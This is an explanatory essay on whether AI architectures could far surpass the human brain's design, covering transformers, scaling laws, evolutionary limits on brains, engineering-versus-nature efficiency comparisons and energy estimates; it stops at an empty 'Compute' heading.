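# Can AI designers find cognitive architectures far better than the brain's?

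## What does it mean for an AI design to be free of biology?

The architecture of a learning system is its fixed plan, meaning the parts it has, how they connect and how information flows between them. Natural selection built the human brain's architecture out of living cells, by small inherited changes. Engineers build the architectures of AI systems out of arithmetic on computer chips, and they can use any structure they can write down, including structures that no animal could grow. Since the 1980s a number of philosophers and AI researchers have concluded from this freedom that the brain is one design among very many, that some of the others are far better, and that people (or the machines people build) can find them. One can accept that engineers have this freedom and still doubt these conclusions.

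In this dispute, "better than the brain" can refer to a system's design, what it has learned, or just the machine it runs on.

### Architecture and what surrounds it

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, defined a machine's architecture by the number and types of its interacting components and what they contribute to the capabilities of the whole. The components need not be physical. A chess program has an architecture, and the same program can run on very different chips, so its architecture is distinct from its hardware.

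In a system that learns, three more things lie outside the architecture. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part acts on the next. The training data are the examples the system learns from, and the training method is the procedure that adjusts the weights in response to them. The table below separates all five for a brain and for the first transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the first transformer at Google to translate text and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The brain figures come from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

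| | Human brain | Transformer of 2017 (base model) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 52 distinct cortical areas per hemisphere, other structures, and the main pathways between them | Six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with eight attention heads in each attention step |
| Weights | Strengths of about 10^14 synapses | Learned numbers in the layers' matrices |
| Training data | What the senses deliver over a life | About 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs |
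| Training method | Processes that strengthen and weaken synapses | The Adam optimizer, run for 100,000 steps |
| Hardware | Neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second | Eight NVIDIA P100 chips |

A transformer's architecture is clearly separate from its learned weights, so an engineer can keep the architecture, discard the weights and train again on French. The separation is less clear in the brain. Bostrom describes much of the brain's architecture as fixed from birth or slow to change, while the details of synaptic connections can change within days. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, suggested that human learning may alter the architecture itself by adding new collections of abilities and new links between old ones. Genes and growth have also already shaped a newborn's synapses, so they are not random like an untrained transformer's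 weights. The term "the brain's architecture" is therefore approximate but still usable.

### What a transformer does

Most current language models use only the decoder half of the 2017 design to predict the next piece of a text. The process works roughly as follows, using the sizes of the original base model.

1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of 512 numbers.
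2. It adds to each vector a second one that encodes the token's place in the sequence. Attention by itself does not register word order.
3. In the attention step, each position computes three new vectors from its own: a query, a key and a value. The program multiplies the position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, which gives a score for each pair. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares.
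4. A small network processes each position separately, widening its 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrowing them again.
5. The program repeats the attention step and the small network in every layer, adding each result to what was there before. At the end it turns the last position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

In matrix form, with all the queries, keys and values stacked into Q, K and V, the attention step is

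Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. Eight "heads" carry out the step in parallel, each on vectors of 64 numbers, so that one position can draw on several others for different reasons. A mask blocks access to later positions, since the model would otherwise see the word it has to predict.

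After "the keys to the old cabinet", the next word should be "are" rather than "is" because "keys" is plural. An attention head at "cabinet" can put most of its attention on "keys", four words earlier, and retrieve the plural information in one step.

A recurrent network instead reads the same sentence one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, usually called the hidden state. At each token, it replaces the old state with a new one computed from the old state and the token. The LSTM ("long short-term memory"), the best-known recurrent network before transformers were introduced, adds learned gates that control what enters and leaves the memory. The network has to preserve the plural of "keys" through every update until it reaches the verb, which is much harder over four thousand words than over four.

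Vaswani and colleagues compared the two designs by counting operations. For a text of n tokens, a recurrent layer needs n sequential steps, while an attention layer needs a constant number because it processes all positions at once. But attention compares every position with every other, so with vectors of length d, its operations per layer grow as n²·d, against n·d² for the recurrent layer. At d = 512, attention needs about a fifth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 100 tokens, but about twenty times as many for a document of 10,000 tokens. The transformer's advantage in training therefore depends a good deal on chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications simultaneously.

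The transformer is a fair example of a design unconstrained by biology. It applies the same learned matrices at every position in the text, and its designers did not have to explain how living tissue could copy one set of connection strengths to a thousand places. It also keeps an exact record of all earlier positions, which it can use later.

### The older sense of "cognitive architecture"

Cognitive scientists usually use the phrase "cognitive architecture" differently, to mean a program that lays out the structure of a whole mind. From the 1980s, Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed one called Soar, and John Anderson developed another called ACT-R. Soar keeps a description of the current situation in a working memory and applies if–then rules to it until one action is clearly preferred. If none is, it sets up a subgoal and stores the result as a new rule. ACT-R separates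 a memory for facts from a memory for skills, and its users adjust its timing to match that of people in experiments.

In both senses, the architecture is the part that stays fixed while knowledge changes. The senses differ in how much the designer decides. Soar's designers specified by hand how memory, choice and planning divide the work, whereas a transformer's designers specify only a general mechanism, and any such division has to form in the weights during training. Engineers who now add memory stores, tools and a control loop to a language model fall between the two in how much they specify. The measurements of loss and compute that follow apply to the machine-learning sense.

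### Better at what, and at what cost

Sloman warned in 1996 against expecting a single right architecture. Designs have to meet different sets of requirements, which he called niches. An ant's nervous system, for example, suits an ant's life very well but would be a poor design for writing letters. Comparing designs usually reveals trade-offs among speed, running costs, generality, precision and adaptability.

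Within one niche, a design can be better because it does something its rival cannot, or because it does the same thing with less compute (arithmetic operations), data or energy. Translation results from 2017 show both advantages. The base transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, after about 3.3 × 10^18 operations of training. Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 after about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, seven times as many. But the two systems also differed in their training methods, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the architecture.

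The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treated speed and intelligence as independent, so a system that becomes faster with no other relevant change does not count as more intelligent. Speed is also separate from the quality of an architecture. A brain copied neuron by neuron onto chips that ran it a thousand times faster would be formidable, but its architecture would be no better. Likewise, a program with an inferior design may beat every human at a task if it has enough data and computing power.

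Researchers mostly compare language model designs by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text held out from training. The loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3.0.

Loss falls in a regular way as training grows, and a scaling law is the curve that researchers fit to that fall. In its simplest form, which *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses with slightly different symbols, it reads

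L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

- C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations.
- L(C) is the lowest loss that anyone reached with that much compute, after choosing the best model size, amount of data and settings.
- E is the irreducible loss. It stands for the unpredictability of the text itself and, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes, it would remain with an infinite model and infinite data.
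- A, the coefficient, sets the height of the part that training can remove.
- γ, the exponent, sets how steeply that part falls.

Such curves are good enough to plan with. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI fitted one to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal collection of code.

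Because the exponents are small, lowering the loss by adding compute alone takes a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the MIT group FutureTech measured γ at 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took E, the loss that no predictor can remove, to be 1.9, which means that even a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of about one in seven. With that exponent, halving the removable part of the loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues for an exponent of one-sixth, which would reduce that to 64 times. The gap between these estimates shows how much they depend on the data and the fit.

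A compute multiplier expresses the value of a new design in this currency: it is how many times more training compute the old design needs to match the new one. Some papers call it compute-equivalent gain, a term that Davidson and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for improvements made after training. Gundlach and colleagues define it for training as a function f(C), such that the new design with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old design with compute C. If both designs follow the scaling law with the same E and the same γ, setting their losses equal gives

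f = (A_old / A_new)^(1/γ)

A new architecture that lowers the coefficient by only 10% has a multiplier of about 3 if γ is 0.093, and about 1.9 if γ is one-sixth. A large multiplier can therefore correspond to a modest difference in loss, though even a small difference in loss can be worth a lot of money. If the exponents also differ, f changes with C, so a multiplier means little unless we know how much compute was used to measure it.

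A fair comparison requires tuning each design to its own best settings. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), on machine learning for high-energy physics, describes this as two nested searches, an inner one for the best version of each architecture family under a fixed budget and an outer one for the family with the lowest loss. A careless inner search can make an old design look worse than it is.

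Compute is also a narrow measure. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some advances cut running time and energy without changing the number of operations. Others make training more stable or make the finished model more useful without reducing the compute its initial training takes. The brain can't be placed on any of these curves, because nobody can train brains of different sizes on different compute budgets. A comparison with the brain therefore has to rely on abilities, energy and the amount of experience needed, where the measurements are much rougher.

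### Three claims

The view that AI can far outdo the brain's design combines three claims:

1. Designers may use structures that biology cannot.
2. Some of these structures are far better than the brain.
3. People or machines can find them.

If engineers can build every design that biology could, and others too, then their best possible design is at least as good as the best one biology could build. The gap between the two could be enormous or zero. Some limits come from the task and apply to every design. For example, no architecture can push its expected loss on text below the true value of E. A design better than the brain could also be one that biology could build. Evolution may have missed excellent brains made of ordinary neurons, in which case there would be plenty of room for improvement, but little of it would depend on freedom from biology.

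The existence of a better design does not guarantee that designers will find it either. If a design consisted of 100 independent choices with four options each, there would be about 10^60 possible designs. A machine that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27. Search works only if the designs already tested give some guidance about the untested ones, and nobody can determine whether they do by counting designs. In communications engineering, it took decades to find practical versions of something already proven to exist. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that some codes can carry messages over a noisy line almost without error, at rates close to a fixed limit, but engineers did not find practical codes that came near that limit until the 1990s.

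Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some architectures do worse than their rivals in small experiments but better in large ones. This would make architecture research harder, because a search that relied on small experiments would discard those designs.

### How the idea developed

Sloman wrote about the structure of "the space of possible minds" in 1984, and others adopted the phrase. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes this space as including the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind that someone might build. Sloman wanted to map the space. He expected to find sharp breaks between kinds of design as well as smooth regions, and he said in the 1996 talk that little was known about the space of possible architectures. His work strongly supports the idea that possible designs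 are varied, but it doesn't rank any of them far above the brain, and his insistence on niches makes any overall ranking suspect.

The claim that other designs could be better than evolution's came with Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2002 that "Evolution often finds good ways, but rarely the best ways." He argued that natural selection has no foresight and cannot make two changes that help together but harm separately, whereas human planners routinely make coordinated changes. He therefore included among the likely advantages of artificial minds a catch-all category for everything evolution had failed to come up with. But he acknowledged that the brain had been tested for a long time and that its simpler levels reflected more design effort than a programming team could supply. He advised anyone tidying up the human design to worry about leaving out something important. He also treated whether any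 given approach to AI could achieve the advantages he listed as a separate question. He gave a reason from evolutionary theory to expect better designs, but did not give an example of one.

Chalmers split the argument into premises that an opponent could deny one at a time. He asked whether the method that first produces human-level AI will be "extendible", meaning easy to improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. He thought programming and machine learning probably are extendible, because almost every program could be improved.

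Chalmers then noted two ways to resist the argument. Humans might sit at a limit of intelligence, or at a local peak from which no easy path leads up. Or far more intelligent minds might be possible, but our ability to create intelligence might stop at about our own level. He found neither objection very plausible in advance, but he had no measurements as evidence against them. He also allowed that returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence brings a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. In that case, handing the search to machines would help less than it seems.

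Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide audience, two years after Kaj Sotala had published a similar list of digital advantages. Bostrom argued that fairly small changes in brain volume and wiring separate humans from chimpanzees, with huge consequences, so the far greater changes open to machines will probably have even greater consequences. The comparison shows that such changes can matter a great deal, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture, because volume and wiring changed together.

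The AI Impacts excerpt lists ten advantages. Five concern hardware, such as speed and storage, and four come from being able to edit, copy and coordinate software. Only the last, new modules and algorithms, is directly about architecture. Bostrom's example is a mind with dedicated machinery for engineering or programming, comparable to what humans have for vision. A software copy of a human brain could have most of the other nine advantages just as easily, and it would still have the brain's architecture.

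## Why might evolution have missed much better designs?

New modules and algorithms, the last item on Bostrom's list, are an advantage only if evolution left good ones unused. People who think it did usually point to the limits biology works under. Neurons are slow, running and wiring a brain takes a lot of energy and material, a newborn's head has to fit through the birth canal, and every change had to leave the animal able to survive. Some of these limits probably did shape the brain's architecture. Others mainly restricted its size or what a newborn knows, and at least one of the limits also applies to computer chips.

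### The limits on an evolved brain

A two-gigahertz microprocessor runs ten million times faster than a neuron firing at its peak rate. In a passage reprinted by AI Impacts, Bostrom infers that anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps. Brains therefore need an architecture that does many things at once, and they cannot make a quick decision with an algorithm that has a million dependent steps. The transformer doesn't have this limit, but its design takes rather little advantage of that. It also does most of its work in parallel, and the 2017 version has only six layers in each half.

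Signals in the brain are also slow. They travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second at most, so a brain whose farthest parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 60 centimetres across. The human brain is far smaller, but few of its fibres reach the top speed. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) reports that signals crossing the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves, take a few milliseconds along thick motor fibres and more than 15 along thin prefrontal ones. Thick fibres are faster, but making every fibre thick would take up a lot of room.

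Space in the brain is scarce because wiring grows faster than the tissue it connects. Across 59 mammal species, the volume of white matter (the long-range fibres) grows as the volume of grey matter (the cell bodies and their local connections) raised to the power 1.23, so doubling the grey matter takes about 2.35 times the white matter. White matter has less than 7% of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eaters and nearly 80% in whales and elephants. Werbos and Wack attribute this to geometry, because grey matter is a sheet a few millimetres thick and long connections have to cross the space beneath it. Primates have limited the growth of white matter because a smaller share of their neurons kept long-range connections as their brains grew. A brain that linked every pair among 10,000 points, as a transformer's attention step does, would need about 50 million fibres if each pair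 had its own.

Moving data takes a lot of energy on chips too, though. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a study of more brain-like artificial networks, cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. The paper presents this as a reason to learn from how the brain economizes. If so, part of what looks like a biological handicap is a response to physical constraints that engineers will also face as their systems grow.

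*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns it uses 60%. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports, from measurements in rats and humans, that signalling uses about four times as much of the brain's energy as resting upkeep, and that synapses seem to be the largest consumers. The size of a baby's head was also limited, because walking upright constrains the width of the birth canal. Slower growth after birth would have eased this problem, but a longer helpless childhood was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now.

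The limits on food and birth mostly constrain brain size. Some other mammals have evolved larger brains, and a pilot whale's neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number. Nobody has shown that pilot whales reason better than people, so it isn't obvious that a larger brain would have been enough to improve human reasoning.

The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that the 3 billion letters of human DNA can hold at most about one gigabyte. Identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, several hundred thousand times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore encode rules for growing a brain, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits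 in many places.

A gigabyte is still ample space for an architecture, since programmers can write the 2017 transformer's in a few pages of code. But a gigabyte can't hold all the learned connection strengths of a human brain, so the genome's small size mainly limits what an animal can know at birth.

Even that limit may be useful. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits. They also trained a much smaller network, the artificial "genome", to generate each of those weights from labels for the two neurons it connects. They repeatedly trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to it, and rebuilt the large one from the small one. A genome of about 2,000 numbers, a 322-fold compression, produced a network that read 94% of new digits correctly before any further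 training. Ordinary training reached about 98%, and guessing would give 10%.

Researchers hoped that compression would keep only the most general features and so help with new tasks, but the results were mixed. A network that started from the compressed digit-reader learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. In a harder test, early layers that had passed through the bottleneck did help a network learn to read house numbers. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome 40 times larger than ours, which suggests that evolution could have given us a bigger one. But even a genome that size would be thousands of times too small to list the brain's wiring.

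Selection also had to proceed by small steps. The appendix illustrates Yudkowsky's point about changes that help only when they come together. Bostrom and Sandberg think that our ancestors would have been better off without one, but people with genes for a smaller appendix get appendicitis more often, so selection can't remove it by gradually shrinking it. Even when small steps do help, selection is slow. By their figures, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in ten thousand copies of the gene to half. Slow change can still add up, and evolution has rebuilt the basic plan of the cortex at least once. The cortex of whales and dolphins has no layer IV, the main entry point for sensory signals in land mammals, and has large inverted neurons in another layer instead.

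Finally, animals cannot pass on the connection strengths they learn to their offspring. Each brain has to learn from one life's experience, so an animal with a slow and data-hungry design would die before it learned enough. The same design could be worthwhile for a company, which can pay for slow training once, copy the trained model's weights exactly, and run millions of copies.

### Which advantages are architectural?

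Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that designers of artificial minds may use any algorithm that works, even if it is biologically implausible. Most of the advantages he lists do not depend on that freedom. The table sorts his list and Bostrom's by the source of each advantage.

| Source of the advantage | Bostrom, as excerpted by AI Impacts | Sotala |
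|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster elements; faster internal signals; more elements; more storage; reliability, lifespan and sensors | Greater serial speed; greater parallel power and memory |
| Copying and editing | Easy experiments on the software; exact duplicates; shared goals; shared memories | Copies; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills |
| Architecture | New modules, senses and algorithms | Better algorithms; new mental modules; adjustable motivation; fewer built-in biases |

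Several of Sotala's entries in the bottom row only partly belong there. A bias can be a learned habit, for example, and a designer could remove boredom from a mind without changing how it learns. His evidence for better algorithms comes from production planning, where performance on a benchmark problem improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But this was a well-defined mathematical problem, so the gain doesn't show how much room there is to improve on the brain's way of learning.

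The argument for new modules is that many problems are intractable in general but become easy for a program that exploits the regularities of a special case, as the visual system does with light and surfaces. Sotala takes up Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive two differently written programs as the same piece of code, much as we see an object as blue under yellow or red light. Such a module would probably beat a human programmer's general-purpose reasoning because it was specialised, but a brain with a better module for code would not necessarily learn everything else better. Sotala also accepts that most of the gains depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a large collection of special tricks, improving it could be difficult and slow.

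### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Evolution's limits make it plausible that it missed better designs, but they can also become an excuse for any proposed improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg devised a test for drugs and genetic changes that might enhance people, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. For each proposal, they asked, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no answer, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer, and each gives a different result when applied to the brain.

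Changed tradeoffs mean that the brain suited conditions that no longer hold. Food was scarce and birth was dangerous, so a brain that used more energy or grew for longer could have been a net loss then but a gain today. AI developers, who can draw on a power station, are much further from those conditions than human parents are. This answer supports increasing some of the brain's existing settings, such as size and activity. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, which is far easier than designing a car. The answer gives little reason to expect that a very different architecture would be better.

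Value discordance means that we want something other than what selection rewarded, such as proofs, translations and working code rather than surviving offspring. Hunter-gatherers seldom had to count beyond five or ten, and writing is only about five thousand years old. Someone who ignored their surroundings to concentrate on an abstract problem might have missed a predator. It should therefore be fairly easy to beat the brain at arithmetic or programming. The same reasoning doesn't apply to learning new things in general, because that ability was presumably useful to our ancestors.

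The claim that far better general designs exist depends mainly on the remaining answer, evolutionary restrictions, which are tools or routes that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg divide these into things evolution could not build at all (such as fast silicon chips), local optima where every small change makes the design worse, and improvements that have not had time to spread. They add that the restriction must apply to the result, not just to one way of getting it. Neurons can implement a great many patterns of connections and operations, so showing that evolution could not have used a given architecture would require ruling out every roughly equivalent circuit made of cells, which is much harder than showing that no animal could grow a microchip.

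Lack of time explains flaws in some mental abilities better than in others. Zador notes that the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago, while modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years. Evolution may well have had too little time to refine language and abstract reasoning. The learning machinery beneath them has had far longer to improve, so if it is poor, the more likely cause is that evolution got stuck at a local optimum.

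The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt that brains got stuck in a local optimum. Single-celled organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment, which uses considerable resources. The surplus gives them many ways to do the same chemistry, so random mutations can alter one pathway without killing the cell, and new combinations arise easily. Hanson illustrates this with a toy circuit with four inputs and four outputs. Four logic gates are enough to produce every mapping between them, but random changes readily produce new mappings only when the circuit has around sixteen gates. He suggests that human brains may be similar, with an extra-large set of mental tools that evolution, learning and culture could connect in many ways.

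If Hanson is right, selection favoured brains that were general and easy to improve, and the argument from local optima is weaker. His view still allows for leaner designs. He guesses that one could remove 50% to 90% of the modules from a software copy of a brain before it became much worse at a particular job, though the copy would lose the generality that the spare modules provided. His view also implies that AI progresses by collecting more and better tools, not by discovering a single superior plan. The evidence for all this is indirect, however. Brains can often work around damage, as one would expect of a system with many spare tools, but one would expect the same of a system with one very flexible learning method.

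### Birds, kidneys and machines

We can also compare evolution's designs with engineers' in fields where engineers have competed with it for longer, such as flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals and ten flying machines on two measures: mass moved times distance per unit of energy, and distance per unit of energy. The table gives the middle estimates for four of the twelve.

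| | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Whether the best machine beats the best animal depends on the measure. The machine wins by a factor of 50 when the measure counts mass, but the animal wins by a factor of about 200 on distance alone, largely because a monarch butterfly weighs around half a gram.

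The machines' victory is also weaker than it looks, because it depends entirely on the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft added to the comparison in 2022. Without it, the albatross comes first, with 1.7 to 7.7 times the efficiency of the 747. AI Impacts did not count the energy that entries gained from air currents or sunlight. Anything in level flight must use at least enough energy to overcome drag, so if all that energy were counted, its score on the first measure, multiplied by 9.8 for gravity, could not exceed its ratio of lift to drag. That product is about 6 for the 747, 22 for the albatross and 1,100 for the Zephyr, while the best gliders ever built have ratios of around 70. Most of the energy that kept the Zephyr in the air must therefore be missing from its score, and its real advantage is its solar panels, which no bird could grow.

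The AI researcher Paul Christiano compiled a broader and rougher set of comparisons, which Ajeya Cotra used in a biology-based forecast of AI progress. Human-made devices were typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts in energy or mass. For example, a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or roughly 170 watts on average. Christiano guessed that a kidney uses half a watt, which gives a ratio of about 340.

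Christiano's guess about the kidney's energy use is probably too low. He assumed that kidneys use energy in proportion to their weight, which is about 0.5% of the body's. But Bostrom and Sandberg list the kidneys among five organs that together take 70% of the energy the body uses at rest. If the kidneys took 5% of the body's 80 watts, the ratio would fall to about 40, which would still leave nature well ahead. The comparison for solar power is mixed. Panels convert sunlight somewhat more efficiently than plants do, but by Christiano's estimate they take about 4,000 days to generate the energy equivalent of their cost, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day.

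These cases are evidence against the idea that any competent designer can improve on evolution's work. They also show that a machine can be useful, or far superior on some measure, while being much less efficient than its natural counterpart. Cotra ended up assuming that AI would be ten times less efficient than nature, which would still allow human-level systems. Beyond that, the analogies provide little evidence about minds. The examples are few and not randomly chosen. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a larger project of this kind but lists no results yet. The comparisons are also between whole devices, including their fuel and materials, so even if the machines did better in a fair comparison, that would not show that engineers had found a better layout.

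Intelligence also lacks an agreed measure like joules per kilometre. Zador used this to argue against the usual analogy between birds and aeroplanes. An aeroplane flies faster and higher than a bird and carries more, but it cannot dive into water to catch a fish. He argued that what people call general intelligence is a particular set of human abilities, so only a machine with a brain-like structure could match it. He wrote this in 2019, when he could still say that artificial networks were no match for a four-year-old at language. Transformers have since become fluent in language though they don't much resemble the cortex, so his conclusion looks too strong. His argument is stronger for nest-building and catching prey, because these depend on the design of the bird's whole body.

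### Does evolution show that intelligence is easy to find?

Even if better designs exist, someone still has to find them. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers both argued that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reply that evolution's success may not show that intelligence is easy to find. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone who wonders about the question will still live on a planet where it did, so we would observe that success however hard intelligence was to find.

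How much this objection matters depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. They all evolved, so the fact that you did is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories on which there are more observers like you. There would be vastly more of them if intelligence evolved easily, so your existence becomes overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom find this conclusion hard to accept at face value, because it would outweigh practically any evidence from biology.

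They therefore look for evidence that selection of this kind could not distort. One source is abilities that evolved independently in several lineages, including some that did not lead to us. Another is timing. If intelligence required n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing all of them by time t would grow in proportion to t^n. Humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolves, about 0.8^n would produce it as early as ours did. That is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and it's unlikely that more than one of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

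This is moderately good news for anyone trying to build human-level AI, but a few hard steps could still have been extraordinarily hard. We also can't detect a dead end from the timing. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which the first nervous system to appear fills every niche and prevents better kinds from emerging. If that happened on Earth, evolution may have missed better designs very early, and the fossil record would look the same.

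Engineers also could not simply rerun evolution to find out whether it missed better designs. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of animals within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Engineers could skip much of that work, since a lot of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

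The evolutionary argument also applies only to designs about as good as the human brain, because that is what evolution found. Even a proof that the brain was easy to find would have this limit. Natural selection is wasteful, which makes it more likely that better designs remain to be found, but whether they are much better depends on how close the brain is to the limits on any design.

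## How close is the human brain to the best possible design?

Nobody knows what the best possible design looks like, so people estimate how close the brain is to it by comparing the brain either with existing machines or with the physical limits on any machine. Existing machines already outperform the brain on some measures and do much worse on others.

### Ability

By late 2026, AI systems that bear little resemblance to a brain were helping with work on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a reported Lean 4 formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Lean 4 is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

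They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, and the same five models averaged 85.8% on it. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would do this for only about 61% of families, so the mistakes must cluster in particular questions. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

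The best models did better than individual people on the first question of each family, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that some earlier model got wrong. They also kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its first question, and a single person got those first questions right 90.8% of the time. Since 58% of the questions came with a picture, the 73% figure is less lopsided than it sounds.

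The gap is much wider in the physical world. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) points out that no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that a model generally stops learning when its training ends, whereas a doctor learns from every patient. It calls these gaps architectural and says larger versions of current systems are unlikely to close them. That may be right, but no robot has had anything like a child's years of handling objects, so a lack of experience could explain much of the clumsiness.

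### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years that comes to 1.9 × 10^10 joules, or about 5,300 kilowatt-hours.

Developers seldom publish how much energy their training runs use, but we can estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. At that rate, a run of 10^27 operations would use 10^14 joules, or 28 million kilowatt-hours, about 5,000 times what a brain uses in 30 years. Forethought expected GPT-6 to take 10^29 operations, which would raise the ratio to about 500,000. Real runs use more energy because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and the building needs cooling.

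A lifetime of learning is a closer counterpart to training than evolution is, because the genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows. Some writers prefer the comparison with evolution, which would make the brain's energy use look far larger. A stronger point in the machine's favour is that a model can be copied after it is trained, so the copies share the energy used in training. If a million copies do useful work, each copy's share of a 10^27-operation run is 28 kilowatt-hours.

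The energy needed to run a model is much closer to the brain's. A model that uses 10^11 weights for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 0.02 joules at Forethought's figure for energy per operation. Fetching the weights from memory takes more energy, but even fifty times as much would be one joule per token. The brain of a person speaking two or three words a second uses 7 to 10 joules per word. However, many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens at one joule each would use as much energy as a brain does in about eight minutes.

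Even the brain's figure in this comparison depends on which energy we count. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports on a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that effortful tasks use only 5% more energy than rest. If we count only that extra energy, effortful thinking uses about one watt.

### Compute

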